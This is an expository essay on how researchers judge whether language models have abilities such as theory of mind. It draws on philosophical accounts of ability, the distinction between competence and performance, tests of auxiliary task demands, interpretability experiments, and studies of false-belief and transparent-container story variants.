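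General abilities also vary in range. One player might be able to serve only on a good court with little wind and no distractions, while another can serve almost anywhere. The philosopher Simon Kittle calls the first ability local and the second global, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they lie on a spectrum. A model would have a very local ability if it attributed beliefs correctly only when the containers were opaque and the question was about the person who had been away.

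Some philosophers analyze abilities as dispositions instead of using the conditional. A disposition, such as the fragility of a glass, is still there when packaging stops the glass from breaking. Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this approach still has some of the conditional analysis's problems.

### What it would mean for a model to try

It isn't obvious that a language model tries to do anything. In the encyclopedia, "ability" applies only to agents and their actions, so speaking French is an ability but understanding it isn't. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, take no position on whether models are agents and adapt the conditional analysis to models. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, such as a particular wording of the prompt, it reliably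 succeeds when it tries. By "trying" they mean only that the model's output is best explained as directed at the task.

They need this condition because a high score can be a coincidence. Suppose Kevin correctly sorts a set of vases into Ming vases and forgeries. He may have memorised the labels, or he may be sorting the vases by condition, which happens to give the right result. In either case, his score is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. But Harding and Sharadin add that if Kevin's method gave the right answer for every vase, it would be fair to say that he can detect them. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, would not accept a complete lookup table as evidence that a model had learned the human method of multiplication.

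Harding and Sharadin's test for whether a model is trying to do a task compares its answers across variants of the input. The answer should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. If a model is trying to add when it answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", it should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24 and the same answer when "plus" replaces "+". If the prompt had told the model to output 57 whatever the question, we would expect it to keep answering 57 when 23 became 24, so it wouldn't have been trying to add.

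GPT-3.5 gives mixed results on this test. Its answers changed as they should when Kosinski reversed a story or had John watch Mark move the cat, but not when Ullman asked about Mark instead of John. Harding and Sharadin don't specify how many relevant changes a model has to respond to, so people applying their test could disagree about whether GPT-3.5 was trying to attribute beliefs.

If the wrong answer about Mark wasn't an attempt at the task, it is weaker evidence against the claim of ability. Under their procedure, a researcher asks many questions under several sets of conditions, discards every answer that wasn't an attempt at the task, and checks how often the remaining ones are right. The researcher would discard the wrong answer about Mark, and also the right answer about John if the comparison with Mark's story showed that it wasn't an attempt either. In Pollock's terms, the variant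 would then undercut the claim of ability without rebutting it.

The procedure can inflate scores on questions with only two possible answers. Changing John to Mark reverses the right answer, so a model that changes its answer gets both questions right or both wrong. A model that gets one right and one wrong has given the same answer twice, which counts as not trying, so the researcher discards both answers. Only a model that gets both wrong can count as having tried and failed. A model could therefore fail many variants and still have an excellent score on the answers that remain. Harding and Sharadin partly guard against this by treating the evidence as weaker when few answers are left, and a researcher who uses their procedure should report how many answers she discarded.

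Lehrer's sugar-ball example also has a counterpart for models. Suppose developers trained a model so that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but the model seems to have lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin concede this problem and suggest also requiring that there be something the model is reasonably likely to do that would lead to success.

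### Ability by degrees

The missed putt is easier to explain if ability depends on how often someone succeeds. On Romy Jaster's "success view", which the encyclopedia gives in a simplified form, someone has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. The golfer meets this condition despite her miss. Because proportions can be higher or lower, the view extends easily to the claim that abilities come in degrees.

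A single failure can't refute a claim that a model has some degree of theory of mind, but it can lower a reasonable estimate of that degree. The estimate depends heavily on which situations are relevant. For example, an estimate based on GPT-4's results in the tests by Shapira and colleagues depends on how much weight we give the two categories it failed completely. A shortcut can also produce a high proportion of right answers, so the graded claim also needs something like the condition about trying.

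A claim of ability also needs a success rate and a range of tasks. "GPT-3.5 has some theory of mind" is compatible with almost any set of failures, so it is of very little use in predicting what the model will do.

### A test of the underlying theory

Most of the variants so far test methods only indirectly, by changing a story and looking for a wrong answer. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) designed a test around their view of theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. They looked for three features of such a model. It should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically. It should be abstract, or domain-general, working in situations that look different but share the same structure. And it should be consistent, so that the mental states it infers from an action would lead it to predict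 that action.

They didn't require the model's theory to resemble a human one, whereas Hu and colleagues' strictest definition requires a model both to use a theory and to use the same procedure as people.

In ContainerWorld, a character named Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives the actual contents, what Jason believes about them, and which fruit he likes, and asks which container he would open. Muchovej and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, all 243 combinations and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "box" and "basket". They compared these probabilities with the predictions of rules that combine Jason's beliefs, his desires and the walking distance, and with those of simpler rules that omit some of these factors.

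GPT-4o's answers agreed best with the full set of rules, which the researchers took as a sign that it may be coherent. The test is fairly easy, because the full rules predict "box" 85% of the time. Walking to the basket makes sense only when Jason thinks the box contains nothing he likes. But GPT-4o's answers agreed better with the full rules than with a rule that always predicts "box", because it sometimes correctly predicted that Jason would walk to the basket.

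MovieWorld has the same structure as ContainerWorld. The character, at a foreign film festival where he doesn't speak the language, can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both. Every combination in ContainerWorld has a counterpart in MovieWorld, so Muchovej and colleagues expected GPT-4o's answers in one to predict its answers in the other almost perfectly. They also reversed the task, giving the model an action and asking what the character believed, what he liked, or both.

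| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| The character's action | 0.48 |
| His beliefs | 0.78 |
| His desires | 0.18 |
| His beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that answers in one setting perfectly predicted those in the other, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Only the correlation for beliefs came close to the expected value.

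To test consistency, they used GPT-4o's predictions of actions to calculate which mental states it should infer from each action, and compared these with the ones it did infer. This test assumes that the model reasons by the rules of probability, so they added a more lenient one. They put the mental state GPT-4o had inferred from an action back into the original task and checked whether the model then predicted that action. GPT-4o fell short of what they expected on both tests, in both settings.

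These results are evidence against a single, reliable theory behind GPT-4o's answers, and they are harder to attribute to one confusing word than the failure on Ullman's transparent-bag task. They are weaker evidence that GPT-4o has no theory of mind at all. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with rules, not people, so they don't know whether people's answers would correlate almost perfectly. Someone might reasonably think that a better fruit is worth 50 steps but a better film isn't worth 85 extra minutes. That could lower the correlation for actions without any change in the theory behind them. Muchovej and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o's predictions are "unrelated" to its inferences, but the two can be related without agreeing almost perfectly.

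The researchers tested one version of GPT-4o in November 2024. They expect other models to do similarly but didn't test any. They wanted to learn about GPT-4o's method, but their evidence consists of its answers.

### Predicting a partner and responding to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that a capability such as theory of mind should be defined by the problem it solves, not the method used, and that a system can solve the problem without an explicit model of anyone's mind. But they think most tests measure the wrong behaviour, because they test whether a system can predict what others will do (literal theory of mind) rather than whether it can adapt to them (functional theory of mind).

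In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The measure of functional theory of mind was regret, the number of points per round by which a model fell short of the best possible play. Choosing moves at random would give a regret of about 1.

| Player | Correct predictions of the partner's move | Regret per round |
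|---|---|---|
| Simple program that learns from past rounds | 97.4% | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 |

Llama 2 could predict that its partner would play rock again, but it did little better than chance at playing paper. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been only 0.048. DeepSeek's model, which its developers had trained to reason before answering, played very well but was much worse at predicting. A claim that a model behaves like someone with theory of mind therefore has to specify which behaviour, even if nobody asks how the model does it.

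It's less clear that the bad players lacked an ability to understand minds. When Riemer and colleagues told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what its partner was about to play, it still had a regret of 0.238, almost three times that of the simple program. It no longer had to predict its partner's move, so its remaining mistakes came from choosing its own. Riemer and colleagues think the main difficulty was reasoning over the long record of the game, which is an auxiliary demand.

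### One failure and four claims

Ullman asked GPT-3.5 about Mark, who moved the cat to the box himself, and it answered "basket". Even if this failure is robust and people nearly always answer "box", whether it refutes a claimed ability depends largely on what the claim asserts.

| What "GPT-3.5 has theory of mind" asserts | Does the failure refute it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the answers that people give | Yes, if the claim covers questions like this one | People say "box" and the model says "basket". A claim limited to Kosinski's original stories survives. |
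| It works out its answers as people do | Yes, if it understood where the cat was and what Mark had done | The same method applied to the same facts should give the same answer. |
| It would reliably succeed if it tried, under some conditions | No | The answer may not have been an attempt to attribute a belief, and another prompt might produce one. But the success on John's story is now weaker evidence. |
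| It has the ability to some degree | No, unless the claim states a degree that the failures rule out | Failing one kind of question lowers the estimate by an amount that depends on how common or important such questions are. |

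## Competence, performance and brittleness

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity someone has, from performance, how they do on a given occasion. A golfer who misses an easy putt, for example, can still putt. Performance depends on competence and on everything else the task requires, so a failure could come from either. Kosinski relies on this distinction when he defends the model on the transparent-bag story.

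### Grammar and memory

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of her language and performance as her use of it in concrete situations. Ordinary speech is full of false starts, broken rules and changes of plan, so a linguist who assumed that every recorded sentence directly reflects what the speaker knows would conclude that hardly anyone knows the rules of their own language. Chomsky therefore described an idealised speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by memory limits, distractions or lapses of attention.

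Some sentences are grammatical but hard to understand. "The cat that the dog chased ran away" is easy to follow. "The cat that the dog that the farmer bought chased ran away" applies the same rule once more, and many readers lose track. Chomsky calls such sentences grammatical but not very acceptable, and one of his explanations is limited memory. With pencil and paper, a reader can work out that the farmer bought the dog, the dog chased the cat and the cat ran away. She already knew the rule but couldn't keep all the parts in mind at once.

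Chomsky lists "random or characteristic" errors among the things that don't count against competence. On his view, someone could make the same mistake every time and still have the competence. This matters for language models because critics often point out that the models' mistakes are systematic.

### Fair comparisons

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish competence from performance in machines, as they already do in infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but when psychologists put on a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, babies stare at it for longer than at an object resting on a surface. They seem to know something about gravity, and may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

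One of Firestone's cases involves image classifiers, which are programs trained to label photographs. Some confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". A person would just describe the bars and swirls, but the classifier has to choose from a fixed list that includes "school bus", "bagel" and "starfish". Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction by showing them the patterns and asking them to choose between the machine's label and one or more labels picked at random from the list. People chose the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

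Part of the difference between people and classifiers came from the way they had to answer. Agreement above chance is a weak standard, though, and people may have picked "crossword puzzle" only as the least bad option. Firestone accepts this about people and thinks the classifier is doing roughly the same thing.

### Two ways of asking the same question

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, examined whether the test method matters more for weaker models. They measured each of four abilities with two methods, one that added an auxiliary demand, such as understanding a question about language, and one that mostly avoided it.

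| Ability | Higher-demand method | Lower-demand method |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a pattern in a grid of digits | The model writes the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of a set of possible answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | The model writes its answer | Compare the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting one |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word is likely to come next, then measure the probability of the right one | Measure the probability of the right word straight after the passage |
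| Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | Ask which of two sentences is more grammatical | Check which sentence has the higher probability |

In one problem with a tempting wrong answer, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people say $3.

Hu and Frank tested 13 open models from five families, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They called the difference between the two methods the demand gap. If a model is right with probability p, its odds of success are p/(1 − p). For tasks with right and wrong answers, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds under the easier method minus that under the harder one. A model that scores 80% with the easier method and 50% with the harder one has odds of 4 and 1, and a gap of about 1.4.

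Models generally did better with the lower-demand method, and the gap tended to shrink as models got bigger. The link with size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities, but not for resisting tempting answers, where the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. In some model families, the gap did not change much with size. This was true of the Pythia models on both reasoning tasks, and of the Pythia and OLMo models on grammar, where they did little better than guessing when asked which sentence was more grammatical.

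Hu and Frank also tested one OLMo model at ten points during its training, on the digit grids and on word prediction. On both tasks, the lower-demand method gave better results earlier in training. A researcher who used only the higher-demand method would have concluded that the model acquired these abilities later than it did.

The results for the digit grids are harder to interpret than the language results. A model that has not learned the pattern will sometimes pick the right answer from a list, but it will hardly ever write that answer without seeing the list. Some of the gap in small models could therefore come from lucky guesses. The language tasks avoid this problem because both methods offer two choices in the grammar task and measure the probability of the same word in the word-prediction task.

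It also isn't always obvious which method is more demanding. In a study by West and colleagues, models did better when they wrote answers than when they chose from a list. Hu and Frank suggest that the wrong options in that study were unusually misleading.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Kouwenhoven and colleagues for the claim that a model which can't answer a false-belief test in the required format may still show theory of mind in the probabilities it assigns to different completions. This may explain some of GPT-4's errors in the tests by Shapira and colleagues, where it had to choose from a list and sometimes replied "both". It doesn't explain GPT-3.5's failures on Ullman's stories, because Ullman already measured the probabilities of completions.

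### The charge of bias

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf think that critics of language models apply the distinction between competence and performance in only one direction. Their paper *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) compares a student who cheats in an exam with one who knows the material but fails out of nervousness. Psychologists who study people watch for both kinds of case. Researchers who study models often warn that a model may score well without being competent, but they rarely consider that a competent model may score badly.

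Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They leave knowledge out of the definition of competence to avoid the objection that only people can have it.

They call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a model's failure on a test of some competence always shows that it lacks the competence. They list three kinds of obstacle that this assumption overlooks:

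- The task may make an auxiliary demand, like the questions about grammar in Hu and Frank's study.
- The model may not have enough computation available. Many models solve a problem when they can write out intermediate steps but fail when they have to answer at once.
- Another process inside the model may interfere with the one that would give the right answer.

They describe a second bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", which is denying a model's competence merely because it solves a problem differently from people. If a model learned a general method of addition that no human uses, they would say that it can add. A table of memorised sums wouldn't count, because it would be useless for new sums. Hu and colleagues would disagree if having an ability means using the human procedure, but both groups worry about memorised answers.

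Shapira and colleagues hold that failing one task rules out theory of mind in general, which comes close to auxiliary oversight. But both they and Ullman allow that something other than a lack of theory of mind may explain some of the failures.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out a related double standard. Linguists discount people's grammatical mistakes when they assess what people know. If researchers discount only people's mistakes, a model has to be nearly perfect to count as having an ability that people exercise imperfectly.

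### Can any failure be excused?

If a defender can blame performance whenever a model fails, no failure could count against a claim of competence. The phrase "under ideal conditions" makes this worse because someone has to decide which conditions are ideal, and almost any model would succeed if those conditions included being given the answer.

Millière and Rathkopf's discussion of grammar questions suggests that an obstacle excuses a failure only if it makes performance worse and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. For example, an inability to keep Mark's knowledge separate from John's belief wouldn't excuse GPT-3.5's wrong answer to the question about Mark, because keeping the two separate is a large part of theory of mind.

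Firestone also gives a case that the distinction doesn't excuse. Kim and colleagues trained nine image classifiers to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. All nine were at or near chance. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best classifier was still not significantly above chance after a million. Kim and colleagues ruled out differences in sharpness of vision. The classifiers had only two labels to choose from, the same two as people, and even ducklings can manage similar tasks. Firestone concludes that these classifiers differed from people in competence. He allows that some other test could still prove him wrong, but few excuses are left. (These were older image classifiers, so the result says little about current models.)

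A defender who blames an obstacle is therefore making a claim that researchers can test, and there are several ways to do so.

If an obstacle caused a model's failure, removing it should let the model succeed. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people, unlike the models, had received instructions, training and feedback. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

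The repair mustn't supply the ability being tested. Walking a model through the transparent-container story, for example, could remove a confusion about the container, or it could supply the inference that the story is meant to test. Retraining raises a bigger problem. Firestone describes classifiers that labelled a picture of a cat with elephant's skin "elephant". The classifiers answered "cat" after researchers retrained them on images where texture didn't help identify the object. He takes this to show that they could have used shape all along but didn't need to. But they may have acquired that ability during the retraining. Lampinen's repair is easier to interpret, because putting examples in a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters.

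Varying an obstacle's difficulty can help show whether it causes a failure. If people misunderstand nested sentences because of limited memory, they should do worse as the nesting deepens, and they do. If a model fails at analogies in a scrambled alphabet because it has trouble counting, it should make more errors when it has to count further. This test is informative only if the demands on the target ability stay the same. In Hu and Frank's arithmetic example, using bigger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder, while turning a sum into a story adds a different kind of demand.

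Researchers can also vary how much computation a model does before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf discuss Huginn, an experimental model that repeats an internal computation a variable number of times. In one test sentence, someone is putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. With few repetitions, Huginn favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, and with more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". This is a single example, but Huginn's scores on reasoning tests also rose with more repetitions.

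Random errors suggest slips, and systematic errors suggest a common cause, but that cause need not be a lack of competence. Many people who wrongly say that the coat costs $3 can do the algebra when they slow down. A model might likewise be able to work out what John believes but give the usual answer because the story looks familiar. To test this, a researcher could ask about see-through containers in stories that look nothing like a false-belief test. If the model gets those right, the familiar story probably caused its earlier errors.

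### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also look inside a model for the computation that the ability requires. Millière and Rathkopf call this the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure, but they warn that finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. The best studies therefore change something inside the model and see whether its answers change as predicted.

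Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this for beliefs in three open models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she believes the bottle contains, because she didn't see Bob fill it.

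Prakash and colleagues propose that the models label each character, container and drink as first or second in order of appearance. Alongside each drink, a model stores the labels of its character and container. A question about Carla and the cup supplies two labels, which the model uses to find that the answer is the second drink. It then uses the label "second drink" to retrieve the word "coffee".

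To test this, they took a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They ran Llama-3-70B, which processes text in a series of layers, on both stories. They then copied its internal state at the end of the prompt from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. When they copied a late layer, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so that layer already contained the answer. When they copied a layer between the 34th and the 52nd, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The proposal predicts this error because the answer in the second story is the first drink, and the first drink in the original story is beer.

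The model matching the story to a familiar one would not easily explain this result. It's less clear how much the result has to do with beliefs, since the same steps would answer the question "What did Carla put in the cup?" Beliefs matter more in the versions that state whether one character can see what the other is doing, and in those Prakash and colleagues found an additional step. They could change the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink by copying in its internal state from a story where the character could see. They describe their evidence about exactly what information this step retrieves as preliminary.

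Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for abstract rules in Llama3-70B. They gave it two examples of a pattern made from arbitrary words, either ABA (such as "lamp, river, lamp") or ABB. The model then completed a third example, with new words, correctly 95% of the time.

They traced this success to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier words to draw on. The earliest group represents each word by its role in the pattern, A or B. The second predicts which role comes next, and the third finds the word that has that role in the new example. When the researchers disabled the most important heads in any one group, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they disabled the least important heads in the same layers instead, it fell to zero only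 after they had disabled almost all of them.

The abstraction isn't perfect, because the first two groups also keep some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on this kind of task also developed heads that represent a word by its role.

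Both studies are evidence against the view that these models get such items right only by shallow shortcuts. They are much weaker evidence about failures, because Prakash and colleagues used only items that the model had answered correctly, and Yang and colleagues did the same when they copied internal states. A model could use the mechanisms found in these studies on the items it passes and something else on the variants it fails. To show that a failure was one of performance rather than competence, researchers would need to find the model running the right computation while giving the wrong answer.

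A model can have a general ability and still give wrong answers, at least if the model is small. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Nanda and colleagues on models trained to do modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. During training, a model developed a general method of adding while it still had memorised answers from earlier. The memorised answers interfered on new sums, causing errors until further training removed them. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this kind of test on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, because the company hasn't released their parameters.

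### Noise, brittleness and narrow ability

Even a real failure could have several explanations. The model's answers may be noisy, meaning they vary by chance. Its success may be brittle, meaning it disappears when features irrelevant to the target ability change. Or the model may have a narrow but real ability, like a child who can add numbers up to 20 and no further. Each explanation should produce a different pattern of results.

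| | Same item repeated | Irrelevant details changed | Other kinds of item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Answers vary | About the same success rate | About the same success rate |
| Brittleness | Answers mostly agree | Success is often lost | Successes and failures follow no limit that makes sense for the ability |
| Narrow ability | Answers mostly agree and are right | Success continues | Success stops at a limit that makes sense for the ability |

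The extra space in Ullman's first version of the transparent-bag story is a clear case of brittleness, because a space has nothing to do with what Sam loves eating. In most of his variants, the model kept the same answer when the right answer changed. Researchers call this brittleness too, although it is the opposite problem.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues describe a kind of brittleness that may be very common. They argue that we should understand language models through the task they were trained to do, predicting text, and they find that accuracy rises with the probability of the text. For example, a model might be better at reversing the words of an ordinary sentence than those of an unlikely one, although the method is the same. Such errors are systematic, because they depend on how probable the text is. But they don't show that the model can't reverse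 words at all, since a bias toward probable text could interfere with its performance, much as limited memory does with people's.

GPT-4's results in the tests by Shapira and colleagues are harder to classify. It got nearly all the original transfer stories right but none of those in two altered categories, which noise can't explain. In both categories, the character can see where the object is when he comes back, though the failures look like brittleness if we think of the changes as "transparent instead of opaque" and "on instead of in". GPT-4 did much better when someone told the character where the object was. Perhaps it could work out what people believe from where they had been and what they had heard, but not from what they could see on their return, which would be a narrow ability with a limit that makes sense.

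A researcher could test this with stories in which the character finds out in other ways, such as by looking through a window or at a security camera. If a model with GPT-4's pattern of results failed these stories too, it would probably have a narrow ability, whereas passing them would make its earlier failures look much more like brittleness.

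## Whether an altered task still tests the same ability

GPT-4's errors about see-through containers count against its having theory of mind only if those stories require nothing that the originals didn't. Ullman argued that his transparent bag story met this condition because the original already depends on Sam being unable to see inside the bag, and because even young children understand the difference between a closed container and an open one. Listing what each version requires makes it easier to judge whether he was right.

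### Listing the demands

To say where John thinks the cat is in the original cat story, a reader has to:

- follow the events and remember where the cat was at each point
- work out that John wasn't there when Mark moved it
- assume that John still believes what he last saw
- keep John's belief separate from the facts.

To answer Ullman's question about Mark, the reader has to follow the same events as in the original task and work out that Mark knows where the cat went because he put it there. The reader no longer has to attribute a false belief, because Mark's belief is true. On this count, the question is demand-preserving because it adds no auxiliary demand, even though it requires less than the original.

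The lists should include amounts as well as kinds, since a long multiplication takes more working memory than a short one.

A model can sometimes pass a less demanding variant without having the ability being tested. For example, it could correctly answer where Mark thinks the cat is by reporting where the cat is, without considering anyone's beliefs. Success on this question is therefore uninformative, but failure still is informative, because someone who can attribute beliefs should get it right. Researchers can solve this problem by scoring the questions about John and Mark as a pair, since a model that always reports where the cat is will get John wrong, and one that always names the first container will get Mark wrong.

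A task's requirements also depend on how one does it. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested models on familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules. In one task, models had to name a particular note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. A musician who remembers the tune as a pattern of intervals can start it in any key, but one who remembers it only in C major also has to transpose the note. So a researcher may be unable to tell whether a variant adds a demand without knowing how the model does the task, which is often in dispute. A model may also need things that nobody would think to list for a person, as GPT-3.5's trouble with an extra space suggests.

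### Four kinds of variant

Most variants fall into one of four groups, which tend to change the demands in different ways.

| Kind of change | Example | What it tends to add | What it tends to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording or objects, same right answer | A phone replaces a fork | Perhaps an unfamiliar word | Help from familiar associations |
| Irrelevant material, same right answer | The story mentions that Sam can't smell what is in the bag | More to remember, and deciding what matters | Usually nothing |
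| A detail that changes the right answer | The bag is transparent | Knowing what the detail implies | Keeping a false belief separate from the facts |
| A different background rule | Addition in base 9 | Understanding the new rule and applying it throughout | Help from memorised answers |

Rewording is usually the safest change. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually found there. Replacing the fork with a phone removes that hint, but the right answer is still the kitchen. A model that fails the new version faces no demand that was absent from the original.

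Irrelevant material adds a demand, because the reader has to work out that it doesn't matter. Whether this demand is auxiliary depends on the ability being tested. Picking out the relevant numbers is arguably part of solving arithmetic problems in real life, but ignoring irrelevant details isn't obviously part of theory of mind.

A model that repeats the usual answer will still be right after both of these changes. Critics like variants that change the right answer because such a model will get them wrong. A defender might reply that the model didn't know what the new detail implied. A weaker reply is that people also slip up when someone changes a familiar question, so resisting the usual answer is an auxiliary demand. That does little to excuse a model that gives the usual answer instead of working out what the character believes, because this is the shortcut the critics suspect.

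### What the transparent bag requires

Kosinski's popcorn story says outright that Sam can't see inside the bag. Ullman deleted that sentence and described the bag as transparent plastic, "so you can see what is inside". To conclude that Sam believes it contains popcorn, a reader has to infer that:

1. people can see into the bag
2. Sam looks inside when she reads the label
3. she recognises what she sees
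4. she trusts her eyes over the label.

People make these inferences so quickly that they hardly notice them, but the inferences don't always hold. If someone finds a clear jar of sugar labeled "salt", she will probably believe the label because salt and sugar look alike. So the third inference works for popcorn and chocolate but not for everything.

A reader of the original story doesn't need to make any of these four inferences, so the transparent-bag version preserves the task's demands only if they count as part of theory of mind. Kosinski's objection that the model may not grasp what "transparent" implies is most naturally read as applying to the first inference. It is not a strong objection to this item, because Ullman's wording stated that inference explicitly and GPT-3.5 still said that Sam believed there was chocolate. The model still had to make the other three inferences itself.

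### Supplying the inferences one at a time

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to identify the missing inference. They used 14 of Shapira and colleagues' transparent-container stories. In one, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream in the freezer, reads its label, which says "jam", and is delighted. The model has to complete "She loves eating" with "ice cream" or "jam".

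Their method, SCALPEL, adds a few words that make one of the inferences for the model, to see whether its score improves. They ran each version of each story 20 times on GPT-3.5 (March 2023 snapshot) and GPT-4 (June 2023 snapshot), giving 280 answers per model for each version.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22.14% | 20.36% |
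| The container is "see-through" | 18.57% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 18.92% | 20.36% |
| She looks carefully at it, then reads the label | 32.86% | 36.07% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37.14% | 40.36% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54.28% | 89.64% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | not tested | 27.14% |
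| She reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | not tested | 55.71% |

Telling the models that anyone could see inside the container made no significant difference, which is further evidence against the simplest version of Kosinski's explanation. GPT-4's score roughly doubled when the researchers added that Anna looked at the container, and rose to almost 90% when they added that she recognised the contents. They never supplied the fourth inference, that Anna would trust what she saw over the label, so GPT-4 must usually have made it without help.

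The last two rows are controls. The successful sentence lengthened the story, putting more words between the label and the question, and it also mentioned Anna's mental state. Either change could have improved the score by itself, so Pi and colleagues tried a sentence of similar length about recognising the label, and another that mentioned Anna's mental state without saying that she knew what was in the container. GPT-4 did better with both than with the basic story, but much worse than when Anna recognised the contents. The researchers designed these controls after seeing the main results, and could run them only on GPT-4 because OpenAI had retired that version of GPT-3.5.

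The controls also suggest that GPT-4 was influenced by what the story drew attention to. It scored 40.36% when Anna just looked, 27.14% when she looked and recognised what the label said, and 55.71% when she visualised what was inside. Some of the improvement in the successful version may therefore come from the words "what is inside", which draw attention to the contents. Those words can't easily explain all of it, because the version with "visualises" also contains them and scored 34 percentage points lower.

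### Scores below chance

GPT-4 gave only 57 right answers out of 280 on the basic versions, while guessing between ice cream and jam would have given about 140. Like its 0% on two kinds of cat story, this points to a systematic error. Something in the stories was leading it to the wrong answer, and the label is the obvious candidate.

A model might pick an answer to a story at random and then stick to it, so 20 runs of one story are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. But a model that did this would get three or fewer of the 14 stories right only about 3% of the time. Pi and colleagues also counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected words exactly, so a model could lose points for answering in the wrong form. This strict scoring can't explain much of GPT-4's low score, because GPT-4 reached almost 90% with the same question and scoring.

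When the story said that Anna looked at the container, GPT-4's score rose but stayed below 50%, so the extra words seem to have weakened the label's influence without overcoming it.

Scores near 50% are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5's score of 54.28% could mean that it was guessing, or that it was nearly always right about some stories and nearly always wrong about others. Pi and colleagues report that both models' results differed noticeably between stories, which is evidence against pure guessing.

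### Is the missing inference part of theory of mind?

According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, Pi and colleagues' results show that many errors on Ullman's variants come from models' limited knowledge of the world, not from a failure to represent beliefs. The suggested reason is that models learn about the world only through language and have never seen a transparent bag. That reason doesn't fit the results very well, because GPT-4 did no better when the story said that anyone could see inside. But the broader claim has some support, because GPT-4 could usually work out what Anna loved eating once the story said that she recognised the contents.

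The missing inference may instead be part of theory of mind. Pi and colleagues think it arguably is, and that someone with a robust theory of mind should be able to make it. Saying that Anna recognises what is in the container is close to saying that she knows it is ice cream. The model then only has to use her knowledge and her delight to work out what she loves eating. If the inference is part of theory of mind, the sentence that led the model to succeed supplied much of the reasoning that the story was meant to test.

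The inference combines the fact that ice cream and jam look different with the fact that a person who sees something distinctive comes to know that it is there. People could reasonably disagree about the inference because only the second fact is about minds. The successful sentence supplied both. A researcher could separate them with a version that says only that ice cream and jam are easy to tell apart by sight. If GPT-4's score rose to 90%, its problem was with recognizing that the two foods look different. If the score stayed around 40%, the problem was probably with the step from seeing to knowing.

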